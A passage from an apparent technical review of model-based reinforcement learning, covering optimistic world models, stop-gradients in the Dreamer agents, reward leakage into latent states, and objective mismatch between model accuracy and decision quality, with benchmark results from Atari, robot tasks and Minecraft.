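In a second grid, the researchers restricted the model to one prediction for each block of 3 by 3 squares. This was too coarse to represent the obstacles, so the model predicted that the agent could sometimes pass through walls. The classifier labelled these predictions unrealistic and lowered the reward near the obstacles, and the agent found a way around them. Without this penalty, the agent tried to go through the wall and never reached the goal.

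On more complex control tasks, the classifier term made performance worse. It penalises the policy for entering situations that the model predicts badly, but an exploring agent needs to see those situations. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore dropped the term from the policy's reward but kept both it and the push toward high value in the model's training. This version, which no longer has the guarantee, produced the puck that slid toward the gripper before contact. In a running task, its model also made the simulated animal more likely to stay upright after a trip.

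The agent still learned despite the false physics. The modified algorithm roughly matched MBPO, a strong method with a conventionally trained model, on three locomotion tasks and outperformed it on four robot-hand tasks. It is unclear how much the optimism helped, because the new training also taught the model to produce transitions realistic enough to fool the classifier. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that greater accuracy explains the robot-hand results. On a drawer-opening task, the agent's value estimates were more accurate than MBPO's, which were so high that MBPO's policy was probably exploiting errors in its model.

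In the grid with noise, reusing an optimistic model sped up learning on difficult tasks that resembled the old one, and did not slow learning when the new task was very different. Optimism learned for one task could still hurt transfer in larger environments, where the agent can't quickly visit every location as it can in a small grid.

### A small dose in Dreamer

Mete and colleagues' 2026 method brings the Kumar and Becker remedy to large world models. They started from DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, and from STORM, a similar agent whose model is a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. Neither trains its world model to maximise return. The new *optimistic dynamics loss* does so by applying the policy's loss to next states instead of actions:

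−α Σ A log p(s′ | s, a) − η Σ H

Here A is the *advantage*, the amount by which an imagined outcome exceeds the critic's estimate. H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how spread out it is. The second term, with its own small weight η, encourages spread-out predictions, because the first could otherwise concentrate them on high-advantage outcomes. The extra loss added 20% to Optimistic DreamerV3's training time on one Atari game.

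The main experiments use α = 0.0001, a thousandth of the weight at which performance collapsed on the pole-balancing task. Too much of the entropy term also hurt performance, and at η = 0.03 the agent learned nothing. Keeping α fixed departs from the 1982 theory. Mete and colleagues also tried decreasing α over time, and they say a constant weight is probably too simple. They have not proved that the neural-network version converges.

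The best-known result for Optimistic DreamerV3 comes from Atari100K, a benchmark of 26 video games in which the agent gets about two hours of play per game. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and human play is 100%. Over ten runs per game, Optimistic DreamerV3 averaged 152.68% and DreamerV3 averaged 97.45%.

Nearly all of this gain comes from two games, based on the scores for individual games. A game in which agents far surpass humans can dominate an average on this scale.

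| Games | DreamerV3 | Optimistic DreamerV3 | Share of the 55.2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | 629% | 1,425% | 30.6 points |
| Up N Down | 219% | 817% | 23.0 points |
| Average of the other 24 | 70.2% | 72.0% | 1.6 points |

In Krull, the improvement came from a few exceptional runs. The mean raw score doubled from 8,320 to 16,816, but the median run fell from 8,955 to 7,215. The gain in Up N Down is more solid, since the median run rose from 14,185 to 51,325. But Up N Down gives rewards frequently, so it isn't a game where agents fail because they never find a reward. Optimistic DreamerV3 had the higher mean in 14 games, the lower mean in 11, and tied in one. The median across the 26 games was about 23% for both agents. These results give little reason to expect optimism of this strength to help or harm an agent in a typical Atari game.

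The case for optimism is stronger in tasks with rare rewards, where the theory predicts a benefit. Optimism raised the mean score from 8.4 to 34.6, out of a maximum of 1,000, on a task that rewards the agent only for swinging a two-jointed pendulum upright. On the sparse version of the pole-balancing task, it raised the mean from 664 to 747. In Private Eye, a game known for its distant rewards, the mean rose from 894 to 1,676, but the median run stayed at 100 and the human score is 69,571. After 40 million training steps, the optimistic agent also scored nearly twice as high as DreamerV3 on that game. In Montezuma's Revenge, another game that is hard to explore, it reached the same score as DreamerV3 with less experience.

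STORM gained less, with its Atari average rising from 75.9% to 80.7%. On Freeway, where it had never scored, it now averaged 6.4 points, but the median was still zero. In Pong it went from winning by 7 points on average to losing by about 1.

### When the agent finds out

Optimism corrects itself if the agent acts on its belief, observes the result, and can still do something else afterward, as with the overrated door. But trying the door only helps if the data can outweigh the bias. The robot that trained with a fixed α of 1 kept overrating its door however often it tried it. Mismatched No More instead leaves the model wrong and corrects the reward that the policy learns from.

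An agent that learns *offline*, from a fixed set of recordings, can't test the beliefs this bias produces. If the recordings contain ten attempts at the door, the agent can't make an eleventh. This is why RAMBO-RL, which learns offline, pushes its model toward pessimism. Eysenbach and colleagues note that penalties for model error have been critical to good performance in offline learning, whereas their own penalty of this kind hindered an agent that could explore.

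Irreversible actions are a harder case, because the agent gets the evidence but can no longer use it. A robot that overrates its ability to drive down a staircase will discover the error only after it falls. The guarantee in the 2020 analysis by Mete and colleagues excludes such situations by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite average time, whatever policy it follows. Levine's warning about risk-seeking agents also applies here, since the rare disasters that an optimistic model underestimates are often irreversible.

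Some optimistic beliefs are never decisively tested. *Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty Should be Refutable* (Ortner, 2008) states in its title the requirement they fail. However many times an agent finds a door locked, it can't prove that the door never opens, because the chance might be one in a million. If the prize behind the door is large enough, an optimistic agent will keep trying. The 2020 analysis also avoids this problem, by assuming that the agent knows in advance which transitions are impossible and the smallest probability that any other transition can have. A robot in a real office doesn't have this information. It may also hold optimistic beliefs about things it can't observe, such as whether fast charging is wearing out its battery. Without a sensor for battery wear, it can charge a thousand times without learning that it was wrong.

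## Stop-gradients and the Dreamer agents

In the standard Dreamer agents, the loss that trains the policy to seek reward never changes the world model, so Optimistic DreamerV3 needed an extra loss. A stop-gradient can keep the policy's loss from changing the world model, but these agents also use stop-gradients for several other purposes. Reward may therefore still be able to distort an agent's predictions even if its equations contain a stop-gradient.

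### A number that training treats as constant

Two rules define the stop-gradient of a number x, written sg(x):

sg(x) = x

d sg(x)/dx = 0

No ordinary function satisfies both, since a function that returns its own input has a slope of 1. The stop-gradient is really an instruction to the software that runs backpropagation: use this number, but treat it as a constant. With x = 3, it changes the derivative of a simple product without changing the product:

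x · x = 9, with derivative 6

x · sg(x) = 9, with derivative 3

sg(x) · sg(x) = 9, with derivative 0

A stop-gradient can also help a training signal get through. DreamerV2, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), describes each moment partly through 32 random choices, each among 32 options. A random choice has no useful derivative, so the program computes "sample + probabilities − sg(probabilities)", where sg is the stop-gradient. The probabilities cancel on the forward pass, leaving the sample, but the gradient still flows through them on the backward pass as if no sampling had happened.

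### Three uses that don't protect beliefs

Stop-gradients are most commonly used to hold a value target fixed. A critic's target for one state includes its own estimate for the next. Suppose the charger robot values the hallway at 0.5 and the spot in front of the dock at 0.9, with no reward in between and no discounting. Training should raise the hallway's value, but the two estimates would also agree if the dock's value fell, and plain backpropagation changes both. With a loss of half the squared difference and a learning rate of 0.1, the hallway's value rises to 0.54 and the dock's drops to 0.86, although the robot has learned nothing bad about the dock. A stop-gradient on the target keeps the dock's value at 0.9.

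Stop-gradients also help encoders that learn by predicting their own next output. Such an encoder can make perfect predictions by mapping every image to the same latent state, a failure called *collapse*. A stop-gradient on the target prevents training from pulling the target toward the prediction. This makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the encoder also produces the latent state that the prediction starts from.

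The remaining use concerns a term in Dreamer's loss called the *KL divergence*, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The dynamics model gives a distribution over the next latent state before the next image arrives, and the encoder gives another once it has the image. Training can close the gap by improving the prediction or by making the encoder's output more like the prediction. Early in training the predictions are poor, so Hafner and colleagues wanted the dynamics model to do most of the adjusting. They split the term in two:

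0.8 · KL(sg(encoder) ‖ prediction) + 0.2 · KL(encoder ‖ sg(prediction))

The total equals the ordinary KL divergence, but four fifths of the weight now falls on the dynamics model. This *KL balancing* improved DreamerV2's score on 44 of 55 Atari games and lowered it on 6. If the encoder's share were too large, the robot would tend to see what it expected, which would distort its beliefs, but not in the direction of reward.

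In each of these uses, the stop-gradient determines which of two quantities changes when they differ. None of these stop-gradients prevents the gradients of a return-maximising loss from reaching the world model.

### Through the model but not into it

The policy may need a gradient that runs through the world model, which makes it harder to protect the model from the policy's loss. Suppose the dynamics model predicts that a motor command a will move the robot φ · a metres toward the dock, where φ is a parameter of the model. If φ is 2 and the policy's command is 0.5, the predicted distance is 1 metre. The policy's loss falls as this distance grows.

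| Stop-gradient on | Formula | Gradient for the command | Gradient for φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | φ · a | 2 | 0.5 |
| The predicted distance | sg(φ · a) | 0 | 0 |
| The model's parameter | sg(φ) · a | 2 | 0 |

With no stop-gradient, training increases both the command and φ. The larger φ makes the model overestimate how far the wheels carry the robot, which is the simplest form of wishful thinking. A stop-gradient on the predicted distance prevents this, but the policy then learns nothing, because its command affects the value only through that distance. The designer needs the setup in the last row, where the gradient passes through the dynamics model to the policy but leaves φ unchanged.

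The original Dreamer gets this result without an explicit sg(φ). Hafner and colleagues gave the world model, the actor and the critic separate sets of parameters, and each loss updates only its own set. The actor's gradient passes from the predicted value back through the imagined states to the actions, but it updates only the actor's parameters.

### One round of training

A training round in DreamerV2 starts with the world model. The agent draws 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps each and computes a latent state s for every step. It then updates the whole world model on one loss:

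L(φ) = −log p(image | s) − log p(reward | s) − log p(continue | s) + β · KL

The first three terms penalise the model for giving a low probability to the observed image, the reward, and whether the episode continued. All four terms send gradients into the encoder and the memory it uses, so reward does help shape the latent state. This is return-predicting leakage, since the model is trained to predict the reward. The "continue" term can also carry information about reward in tasks where failure ends the episode.

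The agent then uses the actor, the dynamics model and the reward predictor to imagine 15 steps ahead from each of these latent states. Over a full Atari run, DreamerV2 trains its policy on 468 billion imagined states but receives only 50 million real inputs, a ratio of nearly 10,000 to 1. Any optimistic bias in the model would therefore affect nearly everything the policy learns.

For each imagined state, the agent estimates the return by combining predicted rewards with the critic's values:

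Vₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λVₜ₊₁]

With λ = 0.95, the estimate V relies mostly on the imagined rewards, and the critic's value at the end of the rollout accounts for all later rewards. The critic trains to match V, with a stop-gradient around V, and the actor trains to increase V.

The original Dreamer trained its actor by sending the gradient of V back through the dynamics model, as in the toy example. DreamerV2 kept this method for simulated robots, but on Atari it used the policy gradient, also known as Reinforce. Reinforce puts the return inside a stop-gradient, which treats it as a plain number, so the actor doesn't need the derivative of the dynamics model. DreamerV3 uses Reinforce for both kinds of task (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*).

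With Reinforce, the gradient of the policy's loss could still reach the world model's encoder through the latent state that the policy takes as input. The encoder could then start mapping images that call for the same action to the same latent state. DreamerV2 prevents this by holding the world model fixed while the actor and critic learn.

The separation is probably looser for DreamerV3's critic, which also trains on recorded sequences, with a weight of 0.3. In one experiment, Hafner and colleagues stopped "reward and value prediction gradients" from shaping the latent state, which implies that value prediction normally helps shape it. Gradients from the critic would still train the latent state to predict returns, but the targets would include the critic's own estimates, which can be too high.

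### Cutting reward off from the latent state

Reward prediction helps shape Dreamer's world model. Hafner and colleagues tested whether the agent needs this, using a slightly earlier version of DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games. In one variant, they put a stop-gradient between the latent state and the reward predictor, so the predictor could still learn to forecast reward but its gradient could not shape the latent state. In another, they blocked the gradient from image reconstruction instead. They counted scores within 5% of each other as ties.

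| | DreamerV2 | Reward gradients stopped | Image gradients stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games better / worse / tied | – | 15 / 22 / 18 | 3 / 51 / 1 |
| Median score (human player = 100%) | 164% | 168% | 4% |
| Mean score (human player = 100%) | 1,133% | 618% | 31% |
| Mean share of the world record, capped at 100% | 25% | 24% | 1% |

The agent hardly learned to play without image gradients, but it did about as well without reward gradients as with them. If stopping reward gradients made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 15 would occur by chance about a third of the time.

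The apparent exception, a fall in the mean from 1,133% to 618%, probably comes from one or two games with very high scores. Removing a normalisation layer, which has nothing to do with reward, also lowered the mean, to 595%, but left the other measures almost unchanged.

To explain the improvement on 15 games, Hafner and colleagues suggest that a latent state may work better in situations new to the agent if it hasn't specialised in the rewards the agent has already found. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and some of those 15 results could be noise.

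They repeated the comparison with DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks, this time stopping the value gradients together with the reward gradients. Performance again depended mainly on image reconstruction. They point out that future agents could therefore learn much of their world model from data without rewards.

A known weakness of reconstruction is that small objects contribute little to the loss. DreamerV2 did poorly on Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspected this was because the ball is a single pixel. The problem can be overcome. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on DreamerV3, the agent scored 940,631 on the same game while still using reconstruction. MuZero, which doesn't reconstruct images, scored 775,304.

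### Dreamer 4 trains in stages

Dreamer 4 applies the idea of learning without rewards. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained the agent to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without letting it interact with the game during training. The agent has to find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

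In the first phase, an encoder learns to compress video frames and a transformer learns to predict the compressed frames that follow, both without using reward. Most of the video doesn't need recorded actions either. When the researchers supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the image accuracy of the model's predictions improved 85% as much as it would have with actions for all of them.

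In the second phase, the transformer also learns to predict the recorded player's actions and rewards for a given task. The encoder is frozen, but these new losses update the transformer alongside the original video loss, so the dynamics model receives reward leakage. Part of this leakage comes from a policy loss, though that loss trains the agent to imitate people and has no term for predicted return.

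The third phase freezes the transformer. The policy improves by reinforcement learning on imagined play, and the return-maximising loss updates only a small network on top of the transformer. A penalty keeps the policy close to the human behaviour it learned earlier. Hafner and colleagues mention that training the whole transformer in this phase brings a small further benefit but takes more computation. The video, reward and imitation losses must then continue, or the transformer would lose those abilities.

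The second phase has two other safeguards against optimism, neither of them a stop-gradient. The first prevents the video predictions from depending on the task. The transformer handles the task in special *agent tokens*, which can use information from the video but can't pass any to the video predictions. Without this restriction, the model might learn that recordings labelled "get a diamond" tend to end with a diamond, and predict one whatever the agent did. The restriction blocks information about the task on the forward pass but lets gradients from the task losses reach the shared parameters on the backward pass, which is the opposite of what a stop-gradient does.

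The other safeguard is the choice of training data. Half the training sequences are a uniform sample of the recordings, and half show a player accomplishing one of the tasks. The policy learns to imitate only the successful half, while the dynamics model trains only on the uniform half, "to avoid optimistic generations". Suppose the charger robot's door opens 20% of the time. If half of the robot's training recordings were a uniform sample and the other half all showed the door opening, a model that fitted this mixture perfectly would predict that the door opens 60% of the time. No stop-gradient could prevent this error, because the loss measures only prediction error and the bias is in the data.

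Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour episodes, the first agent to do so without practising in the game. It made an iron pickaxe, a late step on the way to a diamond, in 29% of episodes. An agent that Hafner and colleagues built from Gemma 3, a model pretrained on far more images and text, made one in 11%. Before any reinforcement learning, the world model was also a better starting point for imitation than Gemma 3, so it had evidently learned much of what a player needs to know by predicting video.

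### MuDreamer reverses the barrier

An agent can do well with the image gradient blocked, which is surprising if Dreamer mostly needs images. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) changes DreamerV3 so that its world model learns from predicting rewards, values, the end of the episode and the action the agent has just taken. It keeps a decoder that reconstructs the image, but puts it behind a stop-gradient so that it can't influence the latent state. The actor's loss still updates only the actor, so the added leakage into the world model comes from the losses for predicting returns.

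On 20 simulated control tasks, MuDreamer averaged 784.7 points and DreamerV3 averaged 739.6. MuDreamer scored higher on 10 tasks, lower on 9, and tied on one. Two tasks with a four-legged robot account for 39 points of the 45-point difference. So the two ways of training a world model work about equally well on the ordinary versions of these tasks.

The difference was much larger when Burchi and Timofte replaced the plain backgrounds with videos of cars driving.

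| Agent | Average score with video backgrounds |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 47.9 |
| DreamerV3 | 83.6 |
| DreamerPro | 445.2 |
| MuDreamer | 517.0 |

DreamerV3 did little better than chance. Its decoder reconstructed the traffic and left out the robot's body, since the background contributes more to the reconstruction loss. MuDreamer's decoder drew the body against a blurred or plain background. Value prediction explains only part of MuDreamer's gain over DreamerV3. DreamerPro, which replaces reconstruction with a self-supervised loss that groups similar images, achieved most of that gain too. Much of the benefit seems to come from not having to reconstruct every pixel.

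MuDreamer does worse when there is little reward to predict. On a pole-balancing task that gives reward only when the pole is upright, it scored 582, while DreamerV3 scored 793. With the video background, MuDreamer scored zero on this task and DreamerV3 scored within a point of zero.

Predicting past actions helps because it gives the encoder something to learn when rewards are absent. Removing only this prediction lowered the average over the 20 ordinary tasks from 784.7 to 648.0. Removing only value prediction lowered it to 628.8, and removing both lowered it to 505.4. These drops are much milder than DreamerV2's collapse when it lost its image gradients. DreamerV2 had no other loss designed to make up for them, so its collapse doesn't show that every agent needs them.

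The MuDreamer experiments also show that a stop-gradient does not guarantee against collapse. Most of the weight in MuDreamer's KL term was already on the part that holds the encoder's output fixed, but on some tasks the encoder's features still shrank toward a constant. *Batch normalisation*, which rescales each feature so that it varies across a batch of examples, solved this. Training became unstable when the encoder's share of the KL term was blocked completely. When the share was too large, details such as the floor and the robot's shadow sometimes turned into patches of plain colour. The best setting gave the encoder 5% of the weight.

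Losing the background helps only while the task stays the same. If someone later asked the robot to count passing cars, DreamerV3's latent state might be more useful.

### The same barrier without a dynamics model

Agents that learn without a dynamics model still need an encoder, so they face a simpler version of this design choice. In *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a widely used method of this kind, the critic estimates the value of an action and the actor learns to choose actions with high estimates. If both use one encoder, training on the actor's loss can raise those estimates by changing the encoder instead of the action. For example, the encoder could learn to give a poster of the dock the same latent state as the real dock.

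Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, introduced SAC-AE, an agent that blocks the actor's gradient before it reaches the encoder's image-processing layers. Those layers learn from image reconstruction and the critic's loss instead. Because blocking the gradient made the training signal take longer to reach the encoder, they also changed how the slow-moving copy of the critic, which supplies its value targets, is updated, so that the copy's image layers update faster than the rest. According to *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021), most later work also blocked the actor's gradient as standard practice.

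Two later experiments also blocked the critic's gradient. *CURL* (2020) uses a contrastive loss to train the encoder to recognise altered versions of the same image. When the researchers stopped the critic's gradient before the image-processing layers, the agent still learned an optimal policy in many environments, but it did much worse on one task where a simulated cheetah has to run. MuDreamer also beat DreamerV3 on a cheetah task, by 873 to 729, so value prediction may be unusually helpful there, but the two pairs of agents differ in too many ways to be sure.

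In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder only to match images taken a short time apart. An agent using this encoder did as well as or better than one whose encoder learned from reward in most of their environments, which included simulated robots, 3D mazes and Atari games. They also trained encoders on recordings of experts and then froze them, and encoders trained on several environments transferred to new tasks. Reward affected the frozen encoders only indirectly, through the recordings, which mostly show the places where a successful agent goes.

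Blocking the actor's gradients matters more than blocking the critic's, and 2025 experiments by Garcin and colleagues help to explain why. When the actor had its own encoder, that encoder lost most of the information about which states follow one another. An encoder that learns from the critic has to tell apart states that share the same best action but differ in expected future reward.

### What a score can miss

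Nearly all of these experiments measure how much reward the agent earns, which is a poor test of whether its beliefs have become more optimistic. In the earlier door example, a small return-maximising term raised the robot's estimate of the chance that the door would open from 20% to 21.7%, but the robot lost no reward, so comparing scores would have shown no effect. A lower score is just as hard to interpret, because an agent whose encoder no longer represents its own body will play badly without being optimistic.

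A few of the experiments do test the model itself. Training MuDreamer's decoder doesn't change the latent state, so its reconstructions show what the other losses preserved there. For Dreamer 4, a person attempted 16 Minecraft tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, and completed 14, compared with 5 in a rival model called Oasis. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built. This resembles wishful thinking, but Oasis may only have learned the pattern from recordings in which people who start a wall usually finish it.

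Neither test compares predicted reward with the reward that actually follows. Berger and colleagues made that comparison for Dreamer-type agents and found that long rollouts overestimated reward, even though no return-maximising loss had reached the model. Blocking that loss therefore doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. To measure how much the block helps, one would train two copies of the same agent, let the actor's loss update the world model in only one of them, and check both models' reward forecasts against the same real sequences of actions. The Dreamer ablations change which prediction losses reach the latent state, but they still block the actor's loss. The Dreamer 4 variant that trains the whole transformer comes closest to removing the block, but the reported benefit is in the agent's performance, and its forecasts could have become more optimistic at the same time.

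## Objective mismatch: why accurate models can give poor decisions

If every gradient from reward is blocked, a world model is trained only to predict accurately. But the agent uses that model to earn reward, and better predictions don't always help. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Objective mismatch arises when a designer optimises one quantity in the hope of improving another that may be only weakly correlated with it. It is the main reason some researchers let reward shape the world model.

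### One agent, two objectives

In the usual design, training sets the model's parameters φ to make the recorded transitions as likely as possible. A planner then looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward:

Model: maximise Σ log p(s′ | s, a; φ)

Planner: maximise E[Σ r(s, a)]

The model's objective has no term for reward, so an error about the carpet can count as much as an error about the dock. Lambert and colleagues trace this design to system identification, in which engineers record how a machine responds across its whole range, fit a model, and use it for any task. That works if the data are nearly unlimited and cover every situation. A learning agent has far less data, and most of it comes from the routes it takes toward its goal.

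Accuracy does come with a guarantee. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that Lambert co-wrote, gives a limit on how far the predicted return can be from the real one. If the agent behaves as it did when it collected the data, the gap is at most

√2 · γ · R · √ε / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward and ε is the model's average error, measured as a KL divergence. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100R. To guarantee a gap of no more than a tenth of that, ε would have to be below about 0.0000005. For a door that opens 20% of the time, the model's belief would have to lie between about 19.96% and 20.04%. Few learned models come close to this, so the guarantee says little about them. It also weakens as the agent's behaviour moves away from the behaviour in the data, which is what learning a better policy involves.

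### How weakly accuracy predicts reward

Lambert and colleagues tested the link between model accuracy and reward on two simulated tasks. They used 1,000 models for cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole, and 2,400 for half cheetah, where a two-legged figure has to run. They measured the probability each model assigned to recorded transitions, then ran a planner with each model and averaged the reward over ten trials. The table shows the correlation between these two measurements for three sets of recordings. If reward always rose in proportion to accuracy, every correlation would be 1.

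| Recordings used to measure accuracy | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| The learning agent's own runs | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole range of states | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even the highest correlation, 0.59, accounts for only about a third of the variation in reward. The near-zero correlation for cartpole is the least surprising, since a model can be wrong about states that a good planner never visits. The low correlation for expert half-cheetah runs is harder to interpret because the models fell into two clusters. Lambert and colleagues link the clusters to early trials in which the simulated cheetah got stuck in a position it could not recover from.

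They also tested the planner repeatedly while a cartpole model was training. Reward and accuracy peaked at very different times. With the best-performing models, reward eventually fell, even though the error on held-out data was still slowly decreasing after 500 passes through the training data.

In another experiment, the researchers searched for a model that was accurate but led to poor decisions. They started with a cartpole model whose plans earned a reward of 176 and changed only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. An evolutionary search looked for changes that lowered the reward, with a large penalty for any loss of accuracy. The resulting model's plans earned 98, though its accuracy had slightly improved. The planned actions were much the same as before except around the 25th step, where a small change in the model's predictions led to a different decision. This proves that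 such models exist close to good ones, but not how often ordinary training produces them, because the search was designed to find them.

The proposed remedy gives more weight to errors that matter for the task. A transition on the best known trajectory gets a weight of 1, and the weight shrinks exponentially with distance from that trajectory. On cartpole, this helped when the training set was small but made results more variable when it was large. Training only on transitions very close to the best trajectory hurt performance, because the planner sometimes left that region and the model had no training data outside it. The method also requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, but finding that trajectory is most of what the agent has to learn.

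### Clouds and a ball

One cause of objective mismatch is that a model has to leave something out. Suppose an agent watches a screen on which clouds drift to the left or right, and a ball drops on the left or right. The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving to the ball's side and 0 otherwise. The clouds determine 1,000 pixels and the ball determines 4. Each pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the latent state can store either the clouds' position or the ball's, but not both.

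If the model has no information about a pixel, its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Leaving out the clouds adds 250 to the total error, and leaving out the ball adds 1. A model trained to reconstruct the image will keep the clouds, which removes 99.6% of the error. The agent then has to guess where the ball is and earns 0.5 on average. A model that kept the ball would be far less accurate, but would let the agent earn 1 every time.

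Adding a reward-prediction loss can change which fact the model keeps. Without the ball's position, the model's best forecast of the reward is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25. If w is the weight on this loss, the total loss is 1 + 0.25w when the model keeps the clouds and 250 when it keeps the ball, so keeping the ball gives the lower loss once w exceeds 996. At the usual weight of 1, the model keeps the clouds with or without the reward loss, so blocking that loss with a stop-gradient would not change the choice. With enough capacity, the model could store both facts and would not have to choose between them.

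Like other return-predicting losses, this one changes what the latent state contains without making the agent optimistic.

### Turning up the reward loss

In *HarmonyDream*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023) found a similar imbalance in DreamerV2. The image loss sums errors over every pixel and colour channel, so the reward loss was about a hundred times smaller. They raised the reward loss's weight from 1 to 10 or 100 on three simulated robot-arm tasks, and the agent learned much faster with a suitable weight.

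To see why, they trained agents on the same fixed recordings of an arm pulling up a lever, varying the weight on the reward loss. With the standard weight, the model learned a false connection between the arm's movements and the lever's. It predicted that the lever would rise, and that the agent would be rewarded, in a case where the arm had failed to lift it. This error resembles wishful thinking, although no return-maximising loss had reached the model. Giving the reward loss a weight of 100 corrected the prediction, because it increased the penalty for predicting reward that didn't arrive.

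These results may help explain why DreamerV2 played Atari about equally well with and without reward gradients. At the standard weight, those gradients might have been too weak to have much effect. But when Ma and colleagues removed the image loss entirely and relied on reward alone, the agent learned less well and its results varied widely.

HarmonyDream sets the weights automatically. It divides each loss L by a learned number σ and adds log(1 + σ), which stops σ from growing without limit. An image loss of 100 and a reward loss of 1 then contribute about 0.99 and 0.62 to the total. On robot tasks, the method improved Dreamer's results by 10 to 69 percentage points. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on a difficult assembly task where DreamerV2 learned nothing useful. The gains were large when the relevant objects were small or the background was distracting, but marginal when the images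 were plain and the objects prominent.

Balancing the losses doesn't guarantee the right choice. In the example with one free slot, HarmonyDream's formula would still favour the clouds, because leaving out the clouds raises the image loss from 1 to 250, while leaving out the ball raises the reward loss only from 0 to 0.25.

### Three ways for reward to enter

The survey covers 46 papers on objective mismatch and sorts their solutions into four categories. Reward can influence a model by weighting its errors, choosing its features, or shifting its predictions, but only shifting its predictions can amount to wishful thinking.

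| Category | Main idea | How reward enters |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution correction | Adjust for training data that don't match the current policy or the real environment | Mostly by weighting errors |
| Control as inference | Derive the model's and policy's training from one inference problem | Usually by shifting predictions upward |
| Value equivalence | Require correct values instead of correct observations | By choosing features; some variants shift predictions |
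| Differentiable planning | Train the model through the planner that uses it | By choosing features; can also shift predictions |

Weighting the training data can bias a model when the weights depend on outcomes, rather than only on the situation and the action. If an agent counts every attempt at the door that opens 20% of the time three times, because the door matters to its plans, the best-fitting belief is still 20%. If it counts only the *successful* attempts three times, the belief rises to 43%. Most distribution-correction methods base the weight on the situation and the action. GAMPS, for example, gives more weight to situations that strongly affect the policy's gradient. DAM is an exception. It weights each recorded trajectory by its return, which makes the model optimistic in the same way as tripling the successes. DAM then corrects the rewards that the policy learns from, and it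 needed this correction to do well in tests on simulated driving.

Control as inference includes VMBPO and Mismatched No More (Eysenbach and colleagues), whose models assign high probability to good outcomes. Methods in this category aren't necessarily optimistic, though. ALM, a later latent-state method, trains its dynamics model to predict the encoder's next output, and its value estimates were consistently too low.

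Value equivalence lets a model ignore anything that doesn't affect value, such as clouds. The survey also places RAMBO-RL and LAMPS here. RAMBO-RL shifts predictions downward, while LAMPS raises the predicted value of situations in the data and lowers it for situations the policy reaches only in imagination.

Differentiable planning is the least obvious case. Some of its methods train the model to reduce errors in value, which is a return-predicting loss. Another, DCEM, adjusts the model to increase the reward that the resulting plans earn in the real environment. This loss maximises return, but it uses real return, whereas the gradient that inflated the robot's belief about the door followed the return that the model predicted. In that example, the robot's real reward drops only when its belief passes 30%. Training on real reward would therefore push down a belief of 45%, but would not favour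 20% over 5%. The model can still end up wrong, but this training doesn't favour an error for predicting a higher return.

### A perfect model that is hard to use

A model can also represent everything that matters and still be hard to plan with. *PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar et al., 2024) illustrates this with a ball thrown toward a wall at a fixed speed. The agent chooses the angle and tries to throw the ball as far as possible. If the ball hits the wall, it sticks, so the distance jumps at the angle that just clears the top. An agent that improves its throw by following gradients gets little help from this jump.

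They compared the true distance function with two neural networks that had learned to approximate it.

| Function the agent used | Error | Shortfall from the best throw |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 16.85 |
| Standard network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| Network designed to be smooth | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The least accurate function gave the best throw because it turned the jump into a slope that the agent could follow. Georgiev and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained three world models of a four-legged robot. The smoother models had larger prediction errors but led to better final policies, although policies trained on the less smooth models improved faster at first. Tests on three more simulated robots gave similar results. They also compared their agent with one that followed gradients through the simulator's exact physics. Their agent scored higher on three of five tasks and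 lower on the other two.

This is good evidence that accuracy isn't all that matters, but it doesn't support letting the policy's gradient update the model. PWM's world model learns to predict latent states and rewards, and its policy loss updates only the policy. The useful distortion came from the choice of network. With that choice fixed, accuracy still mattered, since PWM needed a well-trained world model to earn high rewards.

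### What the newest measurements add

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, looked for the mismatch in a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a world model that predicts the next latent state instead of the next image. A JEPA's loss is hard to interpret because each model has its own latent scale, so they trained a separate decoder to read physical quantities, such as an object's position, from the latent states of real images. They then froze the decoder and applied it to the predicted latent states.

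In one experiment, already trained models were given five more passes through their data. On PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a block to a target, the first pass reduced the prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90% to 94.4%. The next four reduced the error by another 11%, but success hardly changed. Across the 15 models saved after each of the five passes, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. On TwoRoom, where the agent navigates through a doorway, the error fell by 93%, while success fell by 0.7 percentage points, well within the noise.

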